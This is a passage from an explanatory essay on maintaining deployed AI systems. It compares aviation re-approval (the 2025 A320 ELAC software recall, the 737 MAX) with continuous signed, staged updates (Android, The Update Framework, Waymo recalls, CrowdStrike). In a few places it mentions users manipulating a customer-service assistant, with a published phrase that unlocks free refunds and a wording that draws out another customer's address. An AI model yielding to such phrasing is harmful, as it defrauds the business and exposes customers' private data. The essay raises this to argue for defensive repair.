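# Maintaining, repairing and updating deployed AI systems

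## What maintenance means for a machine, a program and a trained model

Maintenance keeps a thing in the condition its users need, or restores it to that condition after a failure. Machines need it because their parts wear out. Software has no parts that wear out, but programmers still spend years changing programs that people already use, because they find faults and because the world around the program changes. A deployed AI system, such as the assistant that answers customers on a shop's website, needs maintenance for the same reasons as a program and for some of its own. The system is built around a trained model, whose weights (a very large set of learned numbers) determine how it turns an input into an output. The system also includes the code that runs the model, its instructions, the documents it draws on, the filters that check it and the tools it can use. Engineers in older fields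 have developed four different approaches to building systems that can be changed safely once people rely on them, and all four are relevant to AI.

### Reliability, maintainability and availability

NASA's (2017) standard for spaceflight systems defines reliability as the probability that an item performs its intended function for a given interval under stated conditions. Maintainability is the ease and speed with which people can restore the item to working order. An item can have one quality without the other. For example, a sealed wristwatch may run for ten years and then have to be thrown away, while an old tractor may break down every month but take only a few hours to fix.

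A machine's reliability and maintainability come largely from its design. Niebel, in *Maintainability Reliability System Effectiveness*, observes that once a design has gone to manufacturing, its reliability can't be changed without a redesign, and improving its maintainability is difficult and costly. Under NASA's definition, maintainability also depends on skilled staff, adequate procedures, test equipment and the place where the work happens. A supplier can therefore make a well-designed machine hard to maintain by withholding the manual.

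Availability, the share of time in which a system is fit for use, combines the two. The usual formula, which NCHRP, the American highway research programme, gives in a report on traffic equipment, is

availability = mean time between failures / (mean time between failures + mean time to repair).

A pump that runs for 1,000 hours between failures and needs 10 hours of repair each time has an availability of 1,000/1,010, or 99.0%. If each repair takes one hour instead, availability rises to 1,000/1,001, or 99.9%, and the time lost over a year of continuous operation falls from about 87 hours to under 9. Making the pump fail a tenth as often, with repairs still taking 10 hours, would give the same availability. *Designing for Maintainability and System Availability* (Lalli and Packard, 1997), a tutorial for engineers, concludes that a designer can reach a given availability through very high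 reliability, easy repair, or some of each. Nobody yet knows how to prevent trained models' failures through design, so their availability has to depend more on easy repair.

Measured availability depends heavily on what counts as repair time. NASA separates inherent availability, which counts only the corrective work as downtime, from operational availability, which also counts waiting, paperwork and the delivery of spare parts. If the one-hour repair has to wait two days for a part, the pump's availability falls from 99.9% to 95.3%. With software, the wait is more often for permission. If a system needs a one-hour change every 1,000 hours, and is switched off for six weeks each time while an authority approves it, the system is available about half the time.

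The formula also assumes that somebody notices the failure. A stopped pump is easy to notice, but an AI assistant that quotes the wrong refund terms keeps answering, and a monitor that only checks whether its server is running won't detect the error. For AI systems, much of the actual time to repair passes before anyone knows about the fault.

### From swapping parts to changing the design

Aerospace engineers make repair quick by dividing a machine into units that a technician can replace on the spot. Lalli and Packard give two criteria for such a unit: high modularity, meaning that it is self-contained, like a power supply, and low connectivity, meaning that few cables join it to the rest of the machine. The technician installs a working unit, and the failed one goes to a workshop, where staff repair, retest and recertify it. The crew must diagnose the fault first, because a display may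 go blank when the screen fails, the power supply fails or a computer stops sending data, and a crew that cannot tell which has happened will replace the wrong part. According to Lalli and Packard, maintenance and logistics often make up 40% to 60% of a system's total cost.

After the exchange the machine is what it was before, built to the same design. Software maintenance differs on just this point. Since code does not wear, a programmer who mends it has changed the design, and every copy of the old version had the same fault. The international standard for this work, which ISO (2022) publishes with two sister bodies, classifies changes by their purpose. Four kinds have long been standard, and each has its counterpart in an AI system:

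- Corrective maintenance removes a fault that has shown itself. The assistant promises refunds after 60 days, the policy allows 30, and someone puts it right.
- Adaptive maintenance keeps the software usable as its surroundings change. The shop replaces its ordering system, and engineers rewrite the assistant's connection to it.
- Perfective maintenance improves something that already works, as when engineers get the assistant to give shorter answers at a lower running cost.
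- Preventive maintenance removes a fault before it does harm. A tester finds a form of words that draws out another customer's address, and engineers block it before any customer tries it.

According to *SWEBOK v4*, a guide to the accepted knowledge of software engineering, the current edition moves new features into a fifth kind of maintenance, called additive maintenance. It also defines emergency maintenance, an unscheduled change that keeps a system running until a proper correction is ready. An example would be a Saturday-night change that switches off the assistant's ability to issue refunds.

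Repairing faults is the smaller part of software maintenance. *SWEBOK v4* reports that over 80% of maintenance is enhancement and adaptation. George Mason University's *Overview of Software Maintenance and Evolution* repeats the older textbook shares of 50% perfective, 25% adaptive, 21% corrective and 4% preventive, but warns that they rest on studies from the early 1980s and probably no longer hold. Both sources attribute most changes in working software to new needs and conditions, which matters more than the exact figures. The first law of software evolution proposed by Meir Lehman, who studied the growth of large programs from the late 1960s, is that people must continually adapt software or it becomes progressively less satisfactory. His second law is that software grows more complex as it evolves unless somebody works to keep the complexity down.

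The word "maintenance" may not apply to a trained model. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) treats retraining a deployed model as a redesign of the whole system. If that is right, engineers can't assume that approval of the original system covers the retrained one, as a technician can after replacing a machine's power supply.

### The parts of a deployed assistant

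Suppose a retailer runs a customer-service assistant on a model that it rents from an AI developer over the internet. Six parts of the system can be changed, by different people and with very different amounts of effort. The times below are rough, and a careful firm will add time to each for its own testing.

| Part | Who can change it | How fast | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model's developer; the retailer only if it buys further training or holds a copy of the weights | Hours or days for a small adjustment, months for a new model | Computing, training data, and retesting every behaviour |
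| Serving code, which passes messages to the model and back | The retailer's engineers or their contractor | Hours to days | Programmers' time and ordinary software tests |
| Prompt, the standing instructions that precede each conversation | Whoever at the retailer has access | Minutes | Almost nothing to write; more to check, since one sentence can affect many answers |
| Retrieved documents, such as the refund policy | The staff who look after those pages | Minutes to hours | Clerical work |
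| Filters on questions and answers | The retailer for its own; the developer for those in its service | Minutes for a rule, days for a trained filter | Harmless messages that the filter blocks by mistake |
| Tools, such as order lookup and refunds | The owners of the software behind each tool | Minutes to withdraw access, days to alter the tool | Loss of the function meanwhile |

The false promise of a 60-day refund shows how the parts interact. The policy page may be out of date, the search step may have fetched last year's page, or the prompt may contain an old figure. The model may also have received the right page and still produced the wrong number. As with the blank display, one symptom has several possible causes, but here there are more of them. If the policy page is out of date, a clerk can quickly correct it. If the model misstated the right page, the retailer can add an instruction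 to the prompt or a filter that catches the number 60. Either may work well enough, but the fault remains in the weights, which the retailer cannot change.

The documents, filters and tools make decent replaceable units by Lalli and Packard's criteria, because each is fairly self-contained and connects to the rest at a few known points. The weights are a single unit, and nearly everything the assistant does passes through them. Anyone who changes a part also needs a record of what ran alongside it, which is why *Scalability and Maintainability Challenges and Solutions in Machine Learning* (2025), a literature review, extends maintainability to tracking versions of the model, its data and its configuration. Without that record, nobody can restore an earlier version of the assistant.

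*Rethinking Issue Resolution for AI/ML Systems* (Adnan, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 closed issue reports, 25 from each of four open-source projects: the machine-learning libraries TensorFlow and scikit-learn, the model-management tool MLflow, and AutoGPT, which builds on a language model. It classed 64 of the issues as concerning AI components, and 28 of those (44%) needed changes outside the production code, compared with 17% of the other issues. This gap overstates how much AI maintenance differs from ordinary software maintenance, because 17 of the 28 needed updates to software libraries or to build and runtime settings, which any programmer would recognise. The other 11 needed changes to prompts, data or training settings. Only 41 of the 988 passages the researchers labelled described activities peculiar to AI. Three of the four projects are tools for building or managing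 models, so the sample provides little evidence about deployed assistants, and the researchers call their findings preliminary.

### Why weights are harder to service than code

If the refund rule were in an ordinary program, a programmer would search for the word "refund", find a line that compares the days since purchase with 60, change the number to 30 and run the tests. A trained model has no such line. It computes its answer a fragment of a word at a time, through many layers of multiplication and addition involving vast numbers of weights. Training set those weights through countless small adjustments, each of which reduced the error on some batch of examples, and it never set any weights aside for refunds. The weights that produce the wrong refund period also help produce the assistant's grammar, politeness and Spanish, so changing them enough to alter one answer may alter others too.

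*Software Maintenance*, from an earlier edition of the SWEBOK software engineering guide, divides maintainability into four measurable qualities, which describe the difficulty of maintaining a trained model more precisely than the word "opaque" does. Analysability is the effort of finding what to change. Programmers already spend about half their maintenance time on this, and a model's weights give them almost nothing to read. Changeability, the effort of making the change, is surprisingly good, because a short training run can alter millions of weights in an afternoon even if nobody understands any of them. Stability concerns unexpected behaviour after a change, and it suffers because many behaviours share the same weights, so a change to one can affect others. Testability suffers because a model may answer the same question differently on different occasions. If it errs in two of 100 trial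 conversations before a repair and in one of 100 after it, the maintainer has learned almost nothing about whether the repair worked.

In one TensorFlow issue that Adnan and colleagues describe, repeated runs gave such inconsistent results that developers struggled to tell whether a patch had improved the model's accuracy. In other cases, fixes that had looked effective in small experiments made predictions worse on larger datasets or distributed machines. Developers usually responded by repeating the runs and comparing the results statistically, which works but makes each repair slower and more expensive.

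The contrast between a program and a trained model is easy to exaggerate. Large old programs can also be too hard for their maintainers to fix, especially when the original developers have left and the documentation is poor. But a program's fault is in a particular line, which a patient maintainer can usually find. *Defining AI-Native Systems* (2026) lists several learned components that work in real deployments, including some that manage caches and allocate memory. It still finds that system operators are understandably reluctant to adopt an opaque component whose small gains rarely justify maintaining it for its lifetime.

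### Why a system should be open to change, and why that is dangerous

The basic argument for requiring maintainability is that testing before release can't find every fault. If a fault appears in one of every 100,000 conversations with an AI assistant, 10,000 test conversations have about a 90% chance of missing it. If the assistant then holds a million conversations a day, customers will meet the fault about ten times daily. More testing helps, but users will always try more things than testers can.

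Even perfect release tests would go out of date, because products, laws and customers' habits change while the model stays as training left it. Specialists call the resulting mismatch drift. Deployed models also face attackers who learn, a problem that mechanical wear does not pose. Someone who wants free refunds, for example, can try a thousand phrasings and publish the one that works. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) therefore makes confidence in a deployed system conditional on the system remaining effective and within scope, and on its risks remaining acceptable.

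When one of those conditions no longer holds, someone has to act. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026) describes maintenance as a control loop in which monitors estimate how far the system has moved from the conditions in which its makers validated it, and the response is to continue, retrain, return to an earlier version, fall back on something else or escalate. If nobody can change the system, most of these responses are unavailable, and its users must endure the fault or withdraw the system.

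Withdrawal is sometimes acceptable. A shop can go back to answering its own telephone, and nobody needs a repair where a replacement is cheap. The argument for repair applies when people have come to depend on a system and have nothing to put in its place. Governments have accepted a mild form of this argument. The AI principles of the OECD (2024), an organisation of mostly rich democracies, ask for mechanisms so that systems which risk undue harm "can be overridden, repaired, and/or decommissioned safely as needed". Because of the "and/or", a supplier could comply by providing only an off switch.

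A serious objection to all this is that any route for updates is also a route for errors and attacks. A system that can be repaired after sale must accept new weights, code or instructions, so anyone who steals the right credentials can send it their own. A bad update, whether malicious or mistaken, can break every copy at once, whereas pumps mostly fail one at a time. *Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems*, citing earlier work by Sculley and colleagues, adds that retraining can amplify a system's biases if the system influences the data it later trains on.

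The objection can be right, as an invented example shows. Suppose that a known fault harms one user in 1,000, that an update would certainly fix it, and that one update in 50 introduces a new fault that harms one user in ten. The expected harm from updating is then one user in 500, twice the harm of doing nothing. But if the supplier first sends the update to one user in 100 and reliably withdraws it when trouble appears, the expected harm from a bad update drops to one user in 50,000, and updating is clearly better. Sealing the system would have blocked the bad update, but it would also have left the original fault in place for any attacker to exploit. The objection therefore applies far more to careless updating than to updating in general, and the remaining dispute is over who should control the update route and what they must check before sending anything through it.

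One approach, familiar from aircraft, is for an authority to approve a fixed design and then approve every later change before anyone installs it. Makers of browsers and phones prefer to update continuously. They sign each update to prove where it came from, release it to a small group of users first, and keep a quick way to undo it. Regulators of medical devices have adopted a third approach, approving the product together with a list of future changes and the tests each change must pass. Farmers and independent mechanics have pressed the makers of tractors and cars to give owners the parts, tools and information to service their machines themselves and keep them running for as long as they like.

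## The first view: approve a fixed design and re-approve every change

In aviation, a public authority either approves each change itself or licenses another organisation to do so. Medical regulators treated the first diagnostic programs built on trained models in much the same way.

### Why a changed version starts without evidence

Suppose 1,000 airliners each fly 3,000 hours in a year with the same flight-control software, and the software never fails. If failures occur at random, at a constant rate of r per hour, the chance of seeing none in n hours is e^(−rn), which is about 5% when rn is 3. The fleet has flown three million hours, so its engineers can say with 95% confidence that the software fails less than once per million hours. If the manufacturer then changes the software, the engineers can't make the same claim about the new version, because it has no flight record yet.

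Even three million failure-free hours are too few to show what regulators require. For a failure that could destroy a large airliner, the usual target is less than one per billion flight hours, and the same fleet would have to fly for a thousand years without a failure to demonstrate that rate. Manufacturers therefore use the design to argue that the system is safe. They analyse what each function does and what happens when a part fails, test the code against its requirements, and show that the code in the aircraft is the code they tested. This argument depends on specific facts about the system, and changing a few lines of code can make one of them false.

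When conventional software changes, people who hold this view ask for new tests only of the functions the change could affect. Engineers trace which functions those are and carry over the existing evidence for the rest. Nobody can yet do this tracing reliably for a trained model, because retraining changes weights that affect many behaviours at once. Anyone who applies the view consistently therefore has to treat a retrained model as a new one and test all of it.

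### From type certificate to return to service

An aircraft design enters service with a type certificate, an authority's finding that the design meets its safety rules. The certificate covers only the models it lists. When the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered repairs to Airbus jets in late 2025, it left out the A320-215 because it had never certified that variant (FAA, *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes*, 2026).

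From then on, the manufacturer and airline practise configuration control, which means recording the parts and software versions each aircraft carries. A new software version gets a new part number, just as a redesigned bracket would. *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), an order from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), permits airlines to fly with one version of a flight computer but not another, although the two ten-digit part numbers differ only in the last digit.

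A manufacturer must get any change to the design approved. It then sends airlines a service bulletin, which tells mechanics how to carry out the work, or a faster alert if the matter is urgent. Airlines can decline many bulletins. But if the authority concludes that a fault makes the type unsafe, it issues an airworthiness directive, and nobody may legally fly an affected aircraft except as the directive allows. An airline may propose another way of removing the danger, but can't use it until the authority accepts it. Once the work is done, an authorised engineer checks it and signs the aircraft's record, and the aircraft returns to service in an approved configuration.

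### The A320 recall of November 2025

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark with 124 people aboard pitched nose-down while cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth, clear air. The incident caused 22 minor injuries and a loss of about 100 feet of altitude, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, which Adam Report's *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026) reproduces. The dive lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, according to the French accident investigators' notice, BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*. The crew diverted to Tampa.

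JetBlue traced the fault to one of the aircraft's elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which turn commands from the pilots or autopilot into movements of the control surfaces, and replaced the unit. Airbus found a wider problem and, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset*, told airlines on 28 November that one type of ELAC was vulnerable to solar flares when it ran software version L104. In the worst case, the computer might move the elevators, which tilt the nose up or down, far enough to overstress the aircraft's structure.

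In *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, Daniels (2026) describes how new software can make a computer more sensitive to radiation. A single high-energy particle may flip a bit in a processor, changing a 0 to a 1. Airliners don't use radiation-hardened chips, which are bigger and slower and use more power, so their designers rely mainly on redundancy. In one common arrangement, three channels make the same calculation and the system discards any result that the other two outvote. Software can also protect against bit flips. The A380's landing gear software, which Daniels helped to write, kept three copies of each critical value so that it could detect a corrupted copy and restore it from another. A new function without these protections would make the aircraft vulnerable to particles that the older software tolerated. Daniels, who also helped to write the main standard for airborne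 software, suspects that L104 contained such a function, but he presents this as a guess.

The cause of the dive is still unproven. BEA's preliminary notice attributes it to a likely switchover between ELACs. Three passengers are suing JetBlue, Airbus and Thales, which made the computer, and their lawyers cite the French finding to dispute the radiation explanation. They also allege that JetBlue already knew of a recurring autopilot fault, according to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*. In July 2026 EASA still described the computer's malfunction as a "possible contributing factor".

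Without waiting for proof, the European regulator, EASA, issued *Emergency Airworthiness Directive 2025-0268-E* (2025) on the day of Airbus's alert. It ordered airlines to replace L104 with the earlier version, L103+, before an aircraft's first flight after 23:59 UTC on 29 November. An aircraft could still make up to three flights without passengers to reach a place where mechanics could do the work. The directive also banned reinstalling L104. The FAA sent American operators a matching order the same day.

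The alert potentially affected about 6,000 aircraft, roughly half of the world's A320-family jets, and some 3,000 jets in the family were in the air when it went out, according to CTV News' *Europe's Airbus issues major A320 recall after flight control incident*. American Airlines, which flies more of these jets than any other airline, had to change about 340 of its 480 and allowed around two hours for each. AirlineGeeks' *Airlines Begin Fleet Fixes After FAA A320 Directive* (2025) reported that American worked through the night and by early Saturday had only four left of the 209 aircraft it had scheduled. On Monday 1 December, three days after the alert, Airbus (2025) announced that fewer than 100 aircraft still needed work.

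The disruption varied between airlines. JetBlue expected to have 137 of its 150 affected jets back in service by Monday and planned to cancel about 20 flights that day. ARY News' *6,000 A320 jets now modified, says Airbus* reports that Avianca, the Colombian airline, had to change more than 70% of its fleet and stopped taking bookings for dates up to 8 December. The FAA estimated three hours of labour, or $255, for each of about 550 US aircraft, but had no figure for the cost of parts.

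Fortune's *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* (2025) reported an initial estimate that about 1,000 older jets would need new hardware and would be grounded until they got it. A day later, industry sources told Reuters that the actual number was smaller, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Airbus eases estimate of A320 recall impact, sources say*. The new hardware was probably a different computer containing much the same old software, not a new design. In *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, Ladkin (2025) agreed with another safety engineer that mechanics must replace the whole computer to change its software on older aircraft, while newer ones accept a download. The part numbers in EASA's later directive fit this account, because both L104 and L103+ exist in a version that mechanics can load with data and a version that they can't.

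### Why the repair took three days

Finding the fault and deciding what to do took 29 of the 32 days between the dive and Airbus's announcement that the work was nearly complete. The repair was quick mainly because L103+ already existed. Regulators had approved it and airlines had flown with it, so there was already evidence for it, and nobody had to write new code or test it over a holiday weekend. Airlines lost whatever L104 had added, and Daniels assumes that Airbus means to restore those functions in a later version with better protection.

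Airlines also had mechanics who knew the procedure and the equipment to carry it out. A mechanic takes a device called a data loader into the cockpit and connects it by cable as a precaution against cyberattacks, according to Oman Observer's *Airbus narrows software crisis as airlines ride out A320 recall*. This prevents an attacker from sending false software to the whole fleet remotely. The precaution delayed at least one major airline, which had too few loaders for dozens of jets.

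Part numbers let the authorities state exactly which computers were no longer allowed, but someone also had to know which aircraft carried them. Daily Sabah's *Majority of recalled A320 jets received required update* cites industry sources who said Airbus had no full, up-to-date picture of the software on each jet, because reports from airlines arrive late. Airlines struggled at first to work out how many of their aircraft the alert covered. Configuration control worked well enough to support a recall in three days, but less well than the theory assumes.

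Both authorities also saved time by using emergency legal powers to act first and consult later. The FAA saved further time by adopting EASA's requirements by reference, with a few listed exceptions, instead of drafting its own.

An AI supplier could return to an earlier version even faster, since it may not need a cable or a mechanic. But it would need to have kept the old weights, along with the prompts, filters and tools its staff tested with them. According to Airbus, the A320's weakness came from a combination of hardware and software, and evidence about either one alone would not have revealed it.

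### Locked algorithms in medicine

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, a program that checks photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes and gives its result without a doctor's interpretation. In the supporting trial of 900 patients at ten primary-care sites, the program correctly identified 87% of the patients who had more than mild disease and 90% of those who did not. These results are for one set of weights, and a retrained version might do better or worse.

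A year later, in a discussion paper on changes to medical software that uses machine learning, the FDA described the learned algorithms it had so far allowed onto the market as typically "locked". A locked algorithm always gives the same result for the same input and does not change with use. A manufacturer could still retrain one, but it then had to test the new version, and would probably need a fresh review if the change went beyond the original authorisation.

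A program that learns from its patients is much harder to regulate than a fixed one. Each round of learning creates a version that hasn't been tested in a trial. Copies in two hospitals soon differ, so a fault that doctors report in one may not exist in the other. An authority can't order everyone back to the last good version unless somebody has stored it. The program may also learn the wrong thing. If it wrongly clears a patient, the patient goes home and the program may never receive the correction. If it raises a false alarm, the patient sees a specialist who finds the mistake. A program that learned only from those corrections would come to raise fewer alarms and miss more disease.

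Locking the program removes these problems but leaves it exposed to drift as cameras, patients and clinical practice change. The FDA's paper acknowledged this risk and proposed that manufacturers could get certain future changes approved in advance.

### What EASA asks of machine learning

EASA has applied the fixed-design principle to trained models. Its machine learning guidance, whose second issue came out in March 2024, covers models that finish learning before approval and excludes those that keep learning in operation. An airline could still collect data in flight, and the manufacturer could use it to train a better model, but the new version would need approval like any other change.

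The guidance also extends configuration control beyond the finished program to the training data and the model. Applicants have to manage versions of both, keep them retrievable, and be able to reproduce the process that turned the data into the model. They must also plan which data to record in service, so they can check whether the assumptions behind the approval still hold. An engineer investigating a learned component after an incident would then have much of what Airbus had for the ELAC, but would not have lines of code to read.

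In November 2025 EASA followed the guidance with its first proposal for rules on trustworthy AI in aviation, and took comments until February 2026. The proposal covers models trained on data in systems that assist people or work alongside them, and leaves more autonomous systems for later. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general requirements to particular fields of aviation.

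### The cost of waiting, and the reply

The most serious objection to this view is that people keep using a system with a known fault while its correction awaits approval. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, Boeing began to revise the flight-control software that had repeatedly pushed the nose down, but airlines kept flying the aircraft. The revision was still unfinished and unapproved in March 2019, when a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. Authorities then grounded the aircraft, and the FAA did not clear it to fly again until November 2020. Much of that time was spent on engineering, so the approval process was not responsible for all of the delay. Still, no earlier version of the MAX was free of the fault, so operators could only fly it with the fault or ground it.

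Approval can also lag behind the engineering in smaller ways. EASA's emergency directive accepted only L103+ as a replacement for L104. The agency did not extend the rule to other suitable versions until July 2026, more than seven months later, after a consultation in April. Until then, an airline would have had to ask for an exception to install a newer, corrected version, though nothing suggests that a better one was available.

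Manufacturers and owners respond to such hurdles by leaving things as they are. Angle-of-attack indicators, which warn a pilot that the wing is about to lose lift, had long been standard in military aircraft, but few light aircraft carried them because of their cost and complexity. The FAA's approval procedure protected pilots from badly made indicators, but it also left most light-aircraft pilots without one. The FAA acknowledged the problem in 2014, when it simplified approval in the hope that more owners would fit them.

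The A320 case also shows that approval doesn't guarantee a sound update, since L104 had gone through the whole process. A contributor to *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?* wrote that everyone was astonished that the makers had got the system right, developed it further and then got it wrong.

Defenders of re-approval can use that remark to support their own view. If a careful manufacturer can spoil a working design while trying to improve it, then a good record for the old version is weak evidence about the new one, and looser control would let more such mistakes through. They can also cite the MAX. The Seattle Times reported in 2019 that Boeing's original safety analysis was based on software that could move the tail by 0.6 degrees at a time, but the delivered version could move it by 2.5. Boeing made the change after the analysis, and FAA engineers who relied on the smaller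 figure did not know about it. On this reading, the change needed stricter re-approval before the aircraft carried any passengers.

Supporters of this view answer the objection about delay by saying that the procedure already adjusts to the level of danger. Manufacturers with a licensed design office can approve many minor changes themselves, and in an emergency an authority can issue an order within a day. That answer is convincing for the A320, where going back was safe. It is much weaker for a customer-service assistant if somebody publishes a phrase that unlocks free refunds and also works on every earlier version. The supplier then has no safe approved version to return to, and people can keep claiming refunds while the fix is under review.

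## The second view: update continuously, with signed delivery, staged release and rollback

Makers of browsers and phones face problems like the published refund phrase every day. They release a fix as soon as it passes their own tests, and they put most of their care into the delivery system. If an authority is involved, it mostly inspects the delivery system and does not review routine updates.

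### How quickly attackers use a known hole

Google's threat analysts measure how long attackers take to exploit a vulnerability (a flaw that lets an outsider misuse a system), counting from the day its patch comes out. The average was 63 days in 2018 and minus one day in 2024, and the analysts estimate minus seven days for 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A negative figure means attackers, on average, started before the patch came out. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that exploits were the most common way into the networks Google's Mandiant investigators examined in 2025, accounting for 32% of intrusions.

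A negative average is weak evidence for fast patching, since nobody can install a patch that doesn't exist, and a few flaws exploited months early can lower the mean. But fast patching still helps, because other attackers often follow the first. In 2025 at least two groups exploited a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, before a patch existed, and Help Net Security reports that three more did so after Microsoft shipped its patches in late July. Customers who installed the patches promptly could still keep out the later groups. Publishing a patch also puts customers who haven't installed it in more danger, because attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to deliver security updates without delay.

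AI that finds vulnerabilities increases the pressure to test and install patches quickly. In August 2025 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of a contest for automated systems that use language models to help find and repair flaws. The finalists' systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in open-source programs and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws. A defender with such a system may have a patch within hours, so most of the remaining delay comes from testing and installing it. An attacker can run the same kind of search on software whose owners update it twice a year. There is less evidence of actual harm. Kutscher does not think AI directly caused breaches in 2025, and blames most successful intrusions on ordinary human and organisational failures.

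### A secure update, step by step

An Android phone follows roughly the sequence below. The check against old releases comes from a draft standard for small connected devices, the IETF's *A Firmware Manifest Information Model* (2021).

1. The supplier builds the update and writes a manifest, a short file that describes the package, the devices it suits and a fingerprint computed from its contents. The supplier signs the manifest with a secret key. Anyone who alters the package changes its fingerprint, and nobody without the key can sign a new manifest.
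2. The device checks the signature, the vendor's identity and a sequence number that only ever rises. An old release still carries a genuine signature, so without the number an attacker could send it again and reopen a hole that the supplier had closed.
3. The device writes the new software into a spare copy of its system storage. Android calls the two copies slots A and B. The phone keeps running from slot A, which the update never touches, so a power cut halfway through leaves a working phone.
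4. The device marks slot B as active, sets a counter of remaining attempts and waits for the user to restart it, as xckevin, in *Android OTA System Updates*, describes.
5. If slot B starts properly, the phone keeps it. If the attempts run out, the bootloader, a small program that runs before the operating system, goes back to slot A.

According to aospbooks, an unofficial guide to Android's code, two full slots roughly double the space that the system takes up, but since Android 11 phones have been able to save space by storing only the blocks that an update changes. A phone can show a notice that it has returned to the old version, but Google's own update program typically doesn't, according to Android Open Source Project's *A/B (seamless) system updates*. The user may then think the hole has been closed when it hasn't, so the supplier needs reports from the phones themselves.

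Steps 2 and 5 conflict, because one forbids old software and the other depends on it. A device therefore shouldn't raise its minimum sequence number until the new version has started successfully. A supplier who wants to return everyone to last month's version has to reissue it under a new, higher number. The A320 mechanics could reinstall L103+ because a directive named it, but a strict version check on a phone would have blocked the older software.

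### Four keys for four attacks

An attacker who can't forge a signature may still control the server or network that a device gets its updates from. The Update Framework, an open design for protecting update systems, divides the signing among four roles, each with its own keys.

| Role | What it signs | Attack it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys that each role may use | Continued use of a stolen key, which the root's holders can revoke and replace |
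| Targets | The size and fingerprint of each file on offer | Swapping a genuine file for a malicious one |
| Snapshot | Which files belong to the same release | Mix-and-match, which combines parts that the supplier never released together |
| Timestamp | Which snapshot is the newest, with an expiry date close at hand | Freezing, which repeats an old answer so that the device never learns of a new patch |

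The division gives the least power to the key that is easiest to steal. The timestamp key signs so often that it has to sit on a connected server, but someone who steals it can't make a device accept new software. The root keys, which can replace all the others, can stay offline with several people, a minimum number of whom must sign together. The Update Framework also has to guard against misuse of rising version numbers. It describes an attack in which the attacker announces an enormous version number, so that every later genuine update looks like an attempt to install an older version.

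Freezing matters most to anyone who relies on fast repair, because the victim's device still reports that it is up to date. The defence is a regular signed message, or heartbeat. If it stops arriving, the device can detect that something is wrong. *Why does it need to be so TUF?*, from Sigstore, a project that signs open-source software, describes the heartbeat as by far the framework's most controversial part, because it addresses a fairly narrow threat. Somebody also has to keep sending the heartbeat for as long as any device depends on it.

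These signatures do not guarantee that an update is safe. In 2020, thousands of customers of the American software company SolarWinds installed correctly signed updates containing a back door that intruders had inserted before the company signed them.

### Cars that change after sale

Uptane, a version of the same framework for vehicles, keeps the four roles so that stealing one key does not necessarily compromise the whole system. UN Regulation 156, which the EU has applied to all new cars since July 2024, requires manufacturers to run a software update management system. An authority audits the system and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. The manufacturer must record which software versions each approved type of car carries, identify the cars an update is meant for, and check that the update is compatible with their other parts. It must also judge whether the update affects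 anything covered by the car's original approval. If it does, the manufacturer needs a further approval before release, as an aircraft maker would. Otherwise it can send the update without one.

The regulation sets conditions for over-the-air updates, which the car receives by radio instead of in a garage. The car must have enough power to finish the update or recover from it. If installation fails, the car must return to its previous software version or enter a safe state. The manufacturer must tell the driver what the update changes, and must prevent the car from being driven during any installation that would make driving unsafe.

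The United States has no such approval. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the road-safety regulator, NHTSA, oversees recalls when a defect appears. On 18 May 2026 seven Waymo robotaxis in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction. The driving software had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). After six cases in April in which its cars passed ramp-closure signs in Phoenix, Waymo had added measures to make them more aware of closures, but these did not prevent the Bay Area incidents.

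Waymo restricted freeway driving the next day. On 8 June it decided to recall all 3,871 vehicles able to use freeways without a driver. It began updating them on 16 June and had updated every driverless vehicle by 29 June. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them higher priority relative to other hazards, and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo needed a day to remove the danger, four weeks to prepare the repair and 13 days to deliver it, so even instant delivery would have saved less than a third of the time.

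Another Waymo recall that spring shows the same split. It covered 3,791 vehicles that might slow down for a flooded road without stopping. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), by early May Waymo had changed only where and in what weather the cars could drive, and was still developing the final remedy. Electrek (2026), by contrast, compared the over-the-air remedy to a smartphone patch. Waymo made the restrictions on 20 April, the day an empty car drove on into a flooded stretch of road. Taking away a function will often be the fastest safe repair for a learned system.

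Unlike most suppliers, Waymo owns every car it updates, knows what software each one runs, and can change it without anyone else's consent. Airbus had to ask its airlines what software their jets were running, and makers of privately owned cars have to wait for owners, who may put off an update for months.

### The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells the Falcon sensor, a security program that runs partly in the kernel, the core of the Windows operating system. A program in the kernel can watch everything, and its errors can stop the whole machine. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two routes by which the company updated the sensor. New sensor code and the sensor's trained models went first to CrowdStrike's own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Small files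 that listed patterns of suspicious behaviour went out without those stages or choices. CrowdStrike regarded these files as configuration data because they contained no code.

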